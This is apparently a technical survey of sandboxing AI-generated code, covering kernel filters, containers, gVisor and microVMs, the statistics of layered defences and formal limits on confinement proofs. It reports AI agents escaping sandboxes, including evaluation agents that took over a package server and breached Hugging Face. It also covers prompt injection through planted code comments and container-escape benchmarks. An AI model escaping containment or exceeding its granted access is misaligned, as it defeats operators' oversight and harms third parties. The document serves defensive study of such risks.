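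Landlock doesn't reduce the kernel code that a program can reach through system calls its rules don't restrict, so it works best together with seccomp. Both are small additions to the kernel, and the whole kernel remains in the trusted computing base.

### Dividing the rules between kernel and supervisor

*Sandlock* combines the two and adds a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox, to make decisions that neither can. It enforces each rule at the earliest point where it can be decided soundly. Before the program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel the rules that don't depend on anything that happens during the run: which directories the program may read or write, which ports it may use, and which system calls it may never make.

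Other decisions depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as the address a connection will go to, the web path in a request, or the arguments one program passes when starting another. For those, the kernel pauses the program and notifies the supervisor, which can allow the call, refuse it or perform it on the program's behalf. The supervisor can therefore let an agent reach one model provider while refusing every other host on the same port. It can also capture changes to files so that a developer can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. Sandlock denies any call it can't decide on without a race between check and use.

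Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* says that the notification mechanism is "explicitly not intended" for implementing security policy. A supervisor can read an address through a pointer into the program's memory and approve it, but if it then lets the original call continue, the kernel reads that memory itself, and the contents may have changed by then.

When a program requests a network connection, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the kernel never reads the original. Before letting a program start another, the supervisor freezes every thread and process that could alter the arguments, and it refuses the call if it can't freeze them. The design is reasonable, but it adds about 7,000 lines of Rust to a trusted computing base that also includes the kernel. *Sandlock* reports ten checks in which the tool allowed or blocked actions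 as the policy required. These checks show that the rules take effect in ordinary cases, but they are little evidence that the supervisor would withstand a program written to defeat it.

The paper excludes kernel vulnerabilities, side channels, attackers who already have privileges on the machine, and deliberate exhaustion of resources that all programs share. Its memory limit counts what a program requests through certain calls. This is enough for buggy code, but the paper considers the kernel's own resource controls stronger against an adversary. It recommends a microVM (a small virtual machine) for hostile code from many customers.

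### What a stronger boundary costs at startup

*Sandlock* argues for a light sandbox partly on speed. It lists startup times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap (a tool that builds small sandboxes from kernel features), 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. The Sandlock figure is the median of 20 runs of a trivial command. The paper also timed Docker with administrator rights and found it 44 times slower than Sandlock, at roughly a quarter of a second. It describes no measurement behind the other four figures in the list, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude, and they come from the makers of the fastest tool listed.

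Even if the figures are roughly right, how much they matter depends on the work. An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute would spend nine seconds starting containers at 300 milliseconds each, and a developer would notice. The example server allows each function five seconds, so a tenth of a second for a virtual machine adds little. The server could also keep a few machines running in reserve, provided that each serves only one function. Reusing a machine would bring back Lampson's leak 0, data kept from an earlier call.

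### Containers

A container is one or more processes with a restricted view of the machine. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (2024) attributes this isolation to Linux namespaces, each of which gives the processes in it their own version of some resource. For instance, a mount namespace gives them a separate file tree, and a network namespace can leave them with no outside connection. Control groups limit memory and processor time. Runtimes such as runc, which Docker uses to start containers, set up the namespaces and control groups, then usually drop some administrator privileges and add a seccomp filter.

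This is a large improvement for the example server. The operator can build a file tree that contains Python, its libraries and the test inputs, but not the key. No name inside the container then refers to the key file, so the function has no name it can pass to the kernel to open it.

A container shares the host's kernel, and Docker's default filter blocks access to only a small part of it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found in *AI Code Sandboxes* that a recent version of the filter allows 361 system calls unconditionally. All the kernel code those calls can reach is part of the trusted computing base. So are the tools that set up the container, including runc, which has about 310,000 lines of Go.

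The tools that set up containers have a long record of failures. *Bulkhead* (2026) collects a decade of flaws in how container software, including Docker, Kubernetes, Podman and runc, resolves file paths. Many arise while trusted tools are preparing the container's files, before its program starts. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes an analysis of 11 container runtimes with working demonstrations for 13 flaws, all of which came from host components exposed inside the container. A defence based on user namespaces, which map the container's administrator to an ordinary user on the host, blocked seven of the nine demonstrations.

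User namespaces protect the host from a container's administrator, but they can also expose more of the kernel to attack if the untrusted program is allowed to create new ones. The program becomes administrator inside any namespace it creates and can then run kernel code that ordinary users never reach. Salaün's guide warns about this, and the newest version of Landlock can restrict it.

The same survey cites a study in which 50 of 88 common exploits (56.82 per cent) worked from inside containers with default settings. These were known exploits, so the proportion isn't the chance that a container fails on a given day. Seccomp, mandatory access control (system-wide rules that users can't override) and dropping privileges did more to prevent privilege escalation than the container's own isolation. This suggests that much of a container's strength comes from optional restrictions, which an operator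 can switch off. Daytona, the container product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, starts its containers in a privileged mode that disables Docker's default filter.

### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the generated function and the host's kernel. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process and implements much of Linux's behaviour. gVisor intercepts the function's system calls and passes them to the Sentry, which keeps its own tables of files, processes and connections and handles many calls without involving the host. When the Sentry does need the host, it makes its own system call, and a seccomp filter limits it to a fixed set of calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 of them.

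A hostile function therefore faces two different bodies of code. It first has to exploit a flaw in the Sentry, which Google wrote separately from Linux in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. If that succeeds, the function controls a process that can make only 84 kinds of system call, and it still has to get past the host kernel or misuse whatever access the Sentry has. That access makes the Sentry part of the trusted computing base. The Sentry has to imitate a large part of Linux, so it can't be tiny, and some software fails or runs slowly where the imitation is incomplete.

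*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, describes an early use of gVisor to run generated programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested model-written Python functions against unit tests. They chose gVisor as the main protection for the host because a malicious container can compromise a machine whose resources it shares. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment. The stated policy was to prevent programs from changing the host, persisting after the run, accessing sensitive resources or sending out data.

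The laboratories have since documented lighter sandboxes for coding agents that run on a developer's own machine. In October 2025, Anthropic described a sandbox for its agent Claude Code that uses bubblewrap on Linux and the Seatbelt kernel mechanism on macOS, and sends network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its Codex command-line agent described Landlock and seccomp on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. These agents need a developer's files and tools, so a sealed environment would suit them less well than it suited the unit tests of 2021. Both sandboxes leave the machine's own kernel exposed to whatever the agent runs.

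### MicroVMs

A virtual machine gives the untrusted program its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, creates virtual machines called microVMs that simulate few devices and start quickly. The program's system calls go to the guest kernel, not the host's. If the program exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it gains control of a virtual machine that contains only the program and its test inputs.

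To affect the host, the guest has to get past the hypervisor, which here consists of KVM and Firecracker. KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel. It uses processor features to run the guest and takes back control when the guest does something the hardware can't complete alone. Firecracker is an ordinary process that simulates devices such as the disk and the network card. The guest can reach those simulated devices and the parts of KVM that serve it, but it can't make system calls to the host.

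The trusted computing base still contains the host Linux kernel, along with the processor, KVM and Firecracker's roughly 85,000 lines of Rust. But the guest can reach much less of the kernel, and if it takes over the Firecracker process, a seccomp filter limits it to 55 system calls.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on one Linux machine. In one test, they ran a short pandas and numpy script 100 times and recorded which kinds of system call each sandbox's host-side process made. They also counted the flaws published between May 2024 and May 2026 in each product's isolation component.

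| Component | Type | Kinds of host call in the test | Published flaws | Classed as escapes to the host | Classed as leaks of host data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container runtime | 62 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers shows roughly how much of the host kernel each design uses in normal work. A second test ran 28 probes for details about the host, such as its processor model and disk serial numbers. Ten probes succeeded in the container, two in gVisor, one in Cloud Hypervisor and none in the other two microVMs. Such details are rarely secret, but they help an attacker identify a machine and guess which flaws it has.

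The comparison assumes one operator running untrusted code on its own machine. It excludes side channels and attacks between customers, so a cloud provider couldn't rely on it alone.

### How often flaws turn up

The table's small counts of published flaws cover only the isolating components. Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws, most of them in drivers and features that no sandboxed program could use. Andronchik and Lokhmakov explain that a container exposes its host to every kernel flaw that an unprivileged program can trigger, while gVisor and microVMs keep most of those flaws out of reach. Their totals don't separate flaws in KVM, which a fair rate for microVMs would have to include, so Firecracker's two flaws understate the risk.

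Google's programme of rewards for working exploits is a better guide to usable kernel flaws. Google (2023) reviewed 42 submissions and reported paying $1.8 million in total. In the preceding year, 60 per cent of submissions used io_uring, a newer interface for reading and writing data quickly, as did every submission that defeated Google's additional protections. Google responded by limiting io_uring in its own products. Blocking one optional interface can therefore stop a large share of known exploits, which is a good argument for strict filters.

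The programme, now called kernelCTF, accepts exploits for both unknown and recently fixed flaws. Google has disabled io_uring on one of its main targets, but researchers still succeed. SecurityWeek reports that one team received $92,337 for demonstrating a container escape in the programme with a flaw named GhostLock, and it lists seven other Linux kernel flaws disclosed in the preceding months. These cases show that skilled people who look for a way through a shared kernel repeatedly find one, for sums that a company or a criminal group could afford. An operator can't use them to estimate how likely the next generated function is to escape.

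The rate of discovery has also risen sharply. TechSpot (2026) reports that each kernel release fixed around 500 catalogued flaws for several years, and that the number has recently risen to nearly 2,000, largely because AI systems now find them. Linux Magazine points out that the flaws haven't multiplied, and that some may have gone unnoticed for years. Fixing more of them should make the kernel safer in the long run. Meanwhile, attackers can use similar tools, and they can learn from each published fix what an unpatched machine is missing.

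MicroVMs have a better record, but they have had flaws too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov initially assumed that Firecracker had no published flaw allowing escape from the virtual machine, but they revised this after two advisories in 2026. One flaw was in a simulated device and could corrupt the Firecracker process's memory. The other was in the helper program that restricts that process, and could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Nobody had published a complete takeover of the host using either flaw. Cloud Hypervisor's first escape-class flaw followed within months, also in a simulated device. Two of these three flaws were memory errors in programs written in Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors.

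A record of no published flaws can be even weaker evidence of security than a record of a few. Libkrun has no published flaws, but it also has no public programme of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking for this reason and think the most likely explanation is that nobody has looked hard enough for flaws.

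Operators can also lose the advantage of a stronger boundary by not updating it. As of May 2026, the default self-hosted version of E2B, a sandbox product built on Firecracker, had used the same Firecracker build for 399 days and had lacked the fix for the memory-corruption flaw for at least 44 days. Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, during which 12 newer versions were released. Daytona uses containers, the weakest of the three designs, but its standard installation included every recent fix for runc. When operators compare products, how quickly each one delivers patches therefore matters as well as which mechanism it uses.

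Testing is just as uneven. The Linux kernel and gVisor undergo continuous public fuzzing. Cloud Hypervisor's repository has 18 fuzzing programs, which its automatic checks compile but don't run. Firecracker's repository contains no fuzzer, though its developers may test it privately. Researchers have proved isolation properties for a few kernels and hypervisors, but all five products in the comparison depend on an ordinary Linux host, which has no such proof. The products' boundaries are narrower than any inside a language runtime, and the generated function can't rewrite them through its own objects. But whether they can contain every program still depends on people having found the flaws that matter and operators having installed the fixes.

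## Do several imperfect layers add up to a safe one?

None of the layers in the last two sections contains every program, so operators stack several of them to make a successful attack less likely. Suppose three layers stand between the generated function and the API key, and each fails against 1 per cent of attacks. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This figure depends almost entirely on independence, which operators rarely have evidence for.

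### Shared causes

Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause common to all three. One attack in a thousand then defeats every layer. The other failures, 0.9 per cent for each layer, coincide by chance less than once in a million attacks. The total failure rate is therefore about one in a thousand, a thousand times worse than the first answer.

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta. If the layers are equally good, the chance that all of them fail is at least beta times the failure rate of a single layer, however many layers there are. Four or even ten layers with the same weakness would still leave the risk at about one in a thousand. Reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut the risk to about one in ten thousand.

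On the example server, the Python interpreter is an obvious shared cause of failure, since a single bug in it could defeat the syntax check, the import allowlist and the reduced built-ins. The kernel is another, because seccomp, Landlock and namespaces all depend on it. People are also a shared cause, since the engineer who writes the rules for every layer may overlook the same file each time, and an operator who installs one update late probably installs the others late too.

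### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Layers that share no component can still fail together, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Eckhardt and Lee published a model of this in 1985. They were studying programs that separate teams write to the same specification, but the model also fits layers, with each layer as a program and each attack as an input.

Suppose each layer fails against attack x with probability θ(x), and that for any given attack the layers fail independently. One layer's average failure rate is then E[θ], the mean of θ over all attacks. Three layers all fail with probability E[θ³], which is at least E[θ]³ and equals it only if every attack is equally hard to stop.

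Suppose that 90 per cent of attacks never pass any layer, and that the other 10 per cent pass each layer with probability 0.1. Each layer still fails against 1 per cent of attacks on average. But all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1³, or once in 10,000. This is a hundred times as often as simple multiplication predicts, because an attack that has passed one layer must belong to the second group, and so has a 10 per cent chance of passing the next layer rather than 1 per cent.

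An attacker who knows which attacks are hard will submit only those. The chance of passing all three layers is then 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The layers haven't changed, and a tester who measured each one against the full mix of attacks would have correctly reported 1 per cent, but that figure doesn't apply to the attacks the server now receives.

### Experiments on independence

Eckhardt and Lee's model is part of a debate about N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of a program and the system takes a majority vote among the outputs. Proponents hoped, as with layered sandboxes, that the failure rate would shrink as a power of the number of versions.

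Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

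Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately.

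In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. In a million random cases, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages and agents did not remove the overlap, and many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

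Voting still helped. Of the million cases, a single program failed on 387 on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of several hundred instead of about three.

Sandbox layers such as a syntax check and a hypervisor do different jobs, so their mistakes probably have less in common than those of 27 students solving the same problem. But the experiments used random test cases, and nobody searched for the inputs on which most programs fail. The results therefore can't be used to set a value of beta for a sandbox. They do show that separate authors and separate code are not enough to justify multiplying the failure rates.

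### Layers that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same attacks are hard for every layer. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions developed by different methods, where an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities of two layers against a given attack, the chance that both fail is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

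The covariance is positive when the attacks more likely to pass one layer are also more likely to pass the other. If it is zero, multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the failure rate of the pair. If it is negative, the pair fails less often than independent layers would. Suppose a tenth of attacks pass a language-level filter with probability 0.1 but never pass a kernel barrier, a different tenth pass the barrier with probability 0.1 but never the filter, and the rest pass neither. Each layer still fails against 1 per cent of attacks, but no attack passes both.

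Littlewood and Strigini applied this way of thinking to security in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004). They argued that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, and that the insights about diversity from reliability research carry over. Probability applies because a defender doesn't know who will attack or which flaws remain. A common objection is that redundancy is useless against a deliberate attacker, because whoever defeats one copy of a defence can defeat them all. This is true of identical copies, since running the same syntax check twice stops nothing extra.

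A layer makes a stack safer by stopping attacks that get past the other layers, so its average score is a poor guide to its value there. A layer that stops only half of all attacks may add more protection than one that stops 99 per cent, if that half includes the attacks the existing layers miss.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum and advises running a container inside the virtual machine to remove unneeded privileges. With this arrangement, a flaw in the guest kernel would defeat the container but not the hypervisor. The two barriers share the processor, the operator and the update schedule, so their failures aren't fully independent, but they have much less in common than two filters in one kernel.

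### What stacked defences have stopped

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) measured the effect of adding defences to a coding agent one after another. The test suite contains 74 scripted attacks, each with a concrete goal such as reading a secret file or making an unapproved commit. After each attack, the test checked files, logs and repository history to determine whether the attack had achieved its goal.

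| Defences in place | Attacks that succeeded | Held for a human reviewer | Stopped outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowlist | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| Allowlist and a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| Commey's broker, with the agent process unconfined | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Commey's full system | 2 | 14 | 58 |

The allowlist restricts paths, Git commands and network hosts. Commey modelled the combination in the third row on what deployed agents use. Adding the sandbox stopped only ten more attacks, all on the file system or through running programs, and most of the attacks still got past both layers. The sandbox confined the commands that the agent started but not the agent process itself, so it did not stop the ten attacks in which that process acted directly. It also stopped none of the eight that left a file for the developer's other tools to run later.

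In Commey's own design, every request goes to a broker, a trusted program that works out which file, program or server the request would really affect before allowing it. A kernel sandbox keeps the agent from bypassing the broker. Without the sandbox, all ten direct attacks succeeded.

Commey also removed defences singly and in pairs, which shows whether they back each other up. One more attack succeeded without the restrictions on Git commands, two more without the sandbox around programs, and five more without both, so two of those five were attacks that either defence could stop alone. An attack that depends on timing succeeded in all ten trials with another pair of defences removed, and in none with either in place. For these three attacks, one defence in the pair could fail and the other would still stop the attack.

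The two successes out of 74 attacks do not estimate how likely the next attack is to succeed. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defences, and found and fixed eight flaws in the system along the way. Commey also reports that extending the suite kept revealing new problems of the same kind. Attacks on the kernel and the sandbox mechanism were out of scope. The 14 attacks that the system held for review are stopped only if a reviewer refuses them. The protection also makes the system less useful, since the full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven complete workflows.

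Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, measured the overlap between checks that read code before it runs. They put comments asking for insecure code into the input of ten small open-weight models and ran three checks on the resulting programs. Of the programs that their full set of five detectors classed as vulnerable, the static analyser Bandit caught 21.4 per cent, a tool that traces untrusted data through the syntax tree caught 32.1 per cent, and a language model judge caught 71.0 per cent. All three together caught 78.4 per cent.

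If the three screeners had missed programs independently, together they would have missed 0.786 × 0.679 × 0.290, or about 15.5 per cent, of the vulnerable programs. They actually missed 21.6 per cent. The tracing tool alone caught 32 per cent of all the vulnerable programs, but Bandit and the tracing tool together caught only about 26 per cent of those the judge missed. The programs that got past the judge were also harder for the other tools to catch, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

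No person checked the labels behind these figures, and the screeners were among the detectors that produced them, so a vulnerable program that every detector missed counted as safe. When Munir and colleagues left the screener under test out of the labelling, joint coverage fell to 74.5 per cent. The screeners also look for weaknesses such as database queries that an outsider can manipulate, not for attempts to escape from a sandbox. The study is evidence of how much checks of the same text overlap, so it is relevant to the server's syntax check but not to its kernel barriers.

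### Repeated attempts and clean records

The calculations so far concern a single attack, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand, a hundred attempts give about a 10 per cent chance, a thousand give 63 per cent and five thousand give more than 99 per cent. Even with p at one in a million, a million attempts give a 63 per cent chance, and the example server has already run a million functions. Attempts are also cheap, as many of the runs in which Marchand and colleagues had models attack containers cost around a dollar.

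The same formula also gives an upper bound on p from a clean record. If N runs have produced no escape, the largest p still reasonably compatible with that record is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − p)^N = 0.05. For large N the solution is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. It gives the bound of about three in a million for the example server's million clean runs. An operator who wants to claim one in a million needs three million clean runs.

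Stacking layers doesn't remove the need for evidence, because someone would still have to show that the layers fail independently. Ruling out a joint failure rate of one in a thousand would take about three thousand realistic attacks with no joint failure, and few operators have data on that many. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical testing can't establish the very high reliability that life-critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at that level either.

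Both calculations treat p as fixed, which is wrong when the program's author adapts. Suppose each of three layers lets through one attempt in a hundred, and the failures are independent. An author who gets no feedback needs about a million attempts to pass all three. But an author who can see which layer rejected a program, and can reuse whatever got past the earlier ones, needs about a hundred attempts per layer, or 300 in total. Error messages that help a model correct its code can supply this feedback.

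The model writing the code can also start to behave differently without any warning in its earlier runs. In *Hidden in the Comments*, between 1.7 and 5.1 per cent of the programs written for ordinary tasks contained a serious weakness, depending on the model. When an insecure instruction was planted in a comment, the range was 77.4 to 92.3 per cent. The tasks also differed, so the increase can't all be attributed to the instruction, but nobody could have predicted it from clean runs on the ordinary tasks, however many there were.

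The deeper problem is that a working escape usually works every time. So p mostly reflects the operator's uncertainty about whether any program can escape the sandbox and whether anyone has found one, rather than a random failure rate. If no such program exists, a billion attempts will fail, and the formula for repeated attempts greatly overstates the risk. If an attacker knows of one, the first attempt succeeds, and so do copies of it on every other machine with the same version and settings. Some escapes depend on timing and occasionally fail, but the attacker can run them again.

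This also means that the risk is concentrated in rare failures rather than spread evenly over many runs. If an operator puts the chance that somebody finds an escape in a given year at 5 per cent, then on average nothing happens in 19 years out of 20, and in the other year the attacker can escape at will until someone notices.

### Escapes and capabilities in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package server and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers also showed in July that Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork could leave its sandbox and reach files on a Mac, a problem that Anthropic partially mitigated. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability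 gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to destinations the operator had not approved. The researchers had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The package server at OpenAI was partly a protective measure, because it let containers install software without contacting public registries directly. A proxy, supervisor or package server reduces what the sandboxed program can reach, but it also gives the program another target to attack, since it accepts the program's requests and usually has privileges the program lacks. Knight and Leveson mention a similar effect in hardware, where redundancy can make the whole system less reliable because it adds components that can fail.

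Models are also getting better at finding such targets. SandboxEscapeBench is a set of 18 container-escape tasks built around known weaknesses that the testers planted. Marchand and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the benchmark, had earlier found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 10 per cent in 2023 to about half in 2025.

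None of this gives a general failure rate for sandboxes. The incident reports don't include the number of agents that ran without escaping, and the benchmark is weak evidence about carefully configured, up-to-date containers. But the trend makes past records without escapes less useful, because a sandbox that held for a year against 2025 models has faced few escape attempts of the kind a 2026 model can make.

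OpenAI concluded from the July incident that each security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. That is surely the right aim, but it is hard to know when a system has achieved it, since the report also describes how unrelated changes over days or weeks can open unintended gaps. For example, two controls that were once independent may come to share a credential.

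### What layers are good for

Layers work best against accidents. A model that makes mistakes doesn't select the attacks that are hardest to stop, so the average over all cases applies, which with the numbers above is once in 10,000 instead of once in a thousand. Even this is probably too pessimistic, because a function that deletes the wrong directory by mistake is very unlikely to also contain a kernel exploit. A single barrier that covers the directory will nearly always be enough, and a second one protects it if somebody misconfigures the first.

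Layers make a deliberate attack harder, because the attacker has to find or buy several working flaws to get a function out of the interpreter, then a container and then a virtual machine. But as the example of the 300 attempts shows, an attacker who can keep partial progress needs only the sum of the effort for each layer, which is much less than the product that the independence calculation suggests. Whether that is enough to deter an attacker depends on what the host holds. Few people would spend weeks on a hypervisor flaw to steal an API key with a $100 spending limit. The same layers might not deter someone who wants a bank's customer records, and they deter everyone less as models make flaws easier to find.

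Layers also give the defender more time to detect an attack. An attacker who has passed one barrier must still get through the rest, and may be noticed while trying. If an attack has an even chance of setting off an alarm at each of three layers, and the alarms are independent, the defender gets at least one warning seven times out of eight. Failed attempts can be conspicuous too. In Marchand and colleagues' longer runs, all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts left the sandbox unresponsive, which an operator would probably notice in a real deployment.

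A warning helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's account, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package server. The responders took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different flaw. The compromise of Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July, two weeks after the first alert, and lasted until 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity inside its own network until 19 July.

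## What would a formal proof of confinement have to show?

A proof of confinement has to cover every program, including those nobody has tried. It can't do this by predicting what each program will do, because no method can predict that for every program.

### What no procedure can decide

No check that the example server runs on generated functions before executing them can accept every harmless one and reject every harmful one. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

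No checker can always tell whether a function would ever read the key. Suppose one could. A function could search through the whole numbers for a counterexample to some conjecture and read the key only if the search ends, so checking whether it ever reads the key would also show whether the search ever ends. The same method would work for any other calculation, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every calculation, whether it halts.

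The server's five-second limit weakens this result a little. A function that must stop within five seconds can take only a limited number of steps, and the server could in principle discover them by running the function. But each run shows the steps for only one input, and running the function is the reason the server needed a sandbox.

Two approaches remain. One is to prove that the mechanism containing the programs enforces the policy no matter what any program does. The other is to use a **sound checker**, which never accepts a program that can break the policy but may reject harmless ones. A checker that rejects everything is sound, so the hard part is building one that accepts enough useful programs. Wrong rejections are less of a problem with generated code than with code that people wrote, because the server can request another version from the model.

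### Rights that spread

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) shows a similar limit for access rights. It represents a system's permissions as a table with a row for each process and a column for each file or other object. Each entry lists the rights the process has to the object, such as reading or owning it. Commands change the table, for instance by letting the owner of a file give another process the right to read it. A designer wants to know whether any sequence of commands could add a particular right to an entry that lacked it. The paper proves that no algorithm can answer this for every system and every starting table.

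Their proof constructs a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each process represents one cell of the machine's tape and owns the process that represents the next cell. A process's rights over itself represent the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's internal state. Each move of the machine is carried out by a command, and the right in question appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

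The tape can grow because commands can create new processes. Without such commands, an algorithm can answer the question, but any such algorithm probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change, although they thought these systems too restricted to be realistic. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later reported an error in their analysis of how hard that case is.

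None of this prevents a proof about one particular system. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to ambiguity in programming language grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people can write a grammar for a language such as Algol and prove it unambiguous. They wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who have to work on restricted or individual cases. This is a reason for a sandbox to have few or no rules for passing on rights. The generated function on the example server never needs to give anyone a right, so its sandbox can leave those rules out, which makes the question easy to answer.

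### Policies that a monitor can enforce

System-call filters and firewalls observe a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor of this type can enforce. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done with other inputs. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

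- each run satisfies or breaks the policy on its own, whatever other runs are possible;
- once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable;
- every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is called a **safety property**. Informally, it requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this rule has to record only whether the program has read a file. "The function never opens the key file" is also a safety property.

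A monitor cannot enforce secrecy in general. Whether a function's output reveals a confidential record depends on what the output would have been if the record had been different, which a single run doesn't show. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. A rule against sending messages after reading a file can do this, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

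Availability causes a different problem. Suppose the policy is that no customer of the server waits forever. However long a customer has waited, the wait might still end, so no finite run breaks the policy and a monitor never has a violation to detect. A policy that no customer waits more than ten seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it either, because time keeps passing after it stops a program. The server's five-second limit on each function is enforceable, because it restricts what the function uses and the operating system can end the process.

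Schneider also showed that several monitors working together enforce the conjunction of their separate policies. A layered sandbox made up entirely of monitors of this type can therefore enforce only safety properties, however many layers it has. The result doesn't apply to tools that analyse or rewrite a program before it runs. Later researchers proved that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties.

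### The parts of a proof

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) distinguished a policy, which defines what a system must guarantee, from a model, which describes what the system does. They recommended finding out what the system's users need, expressing this as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. Only the last of these steps is purely mathematical. If the requirement misstates what the users need, the proof can be correct and the system can still fail them.

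For a sandbox, a complete proof has seven parts:

1. a model of the machine, which defines its possible states and how each operation changes them;
2. a policy, expressed in terms of those states;
3. a start state, including everything in memory when the untrusted program begins;
4. a claim that begins "for every program" and has no exceptions for unlikely ones;
5. an argument that the program can affect the host only through operations in the model, which security researchers call **complete mediation**;
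6. a link from the model to the code that actually runs;
7. a list of the assumptions that the proof takes for granted.

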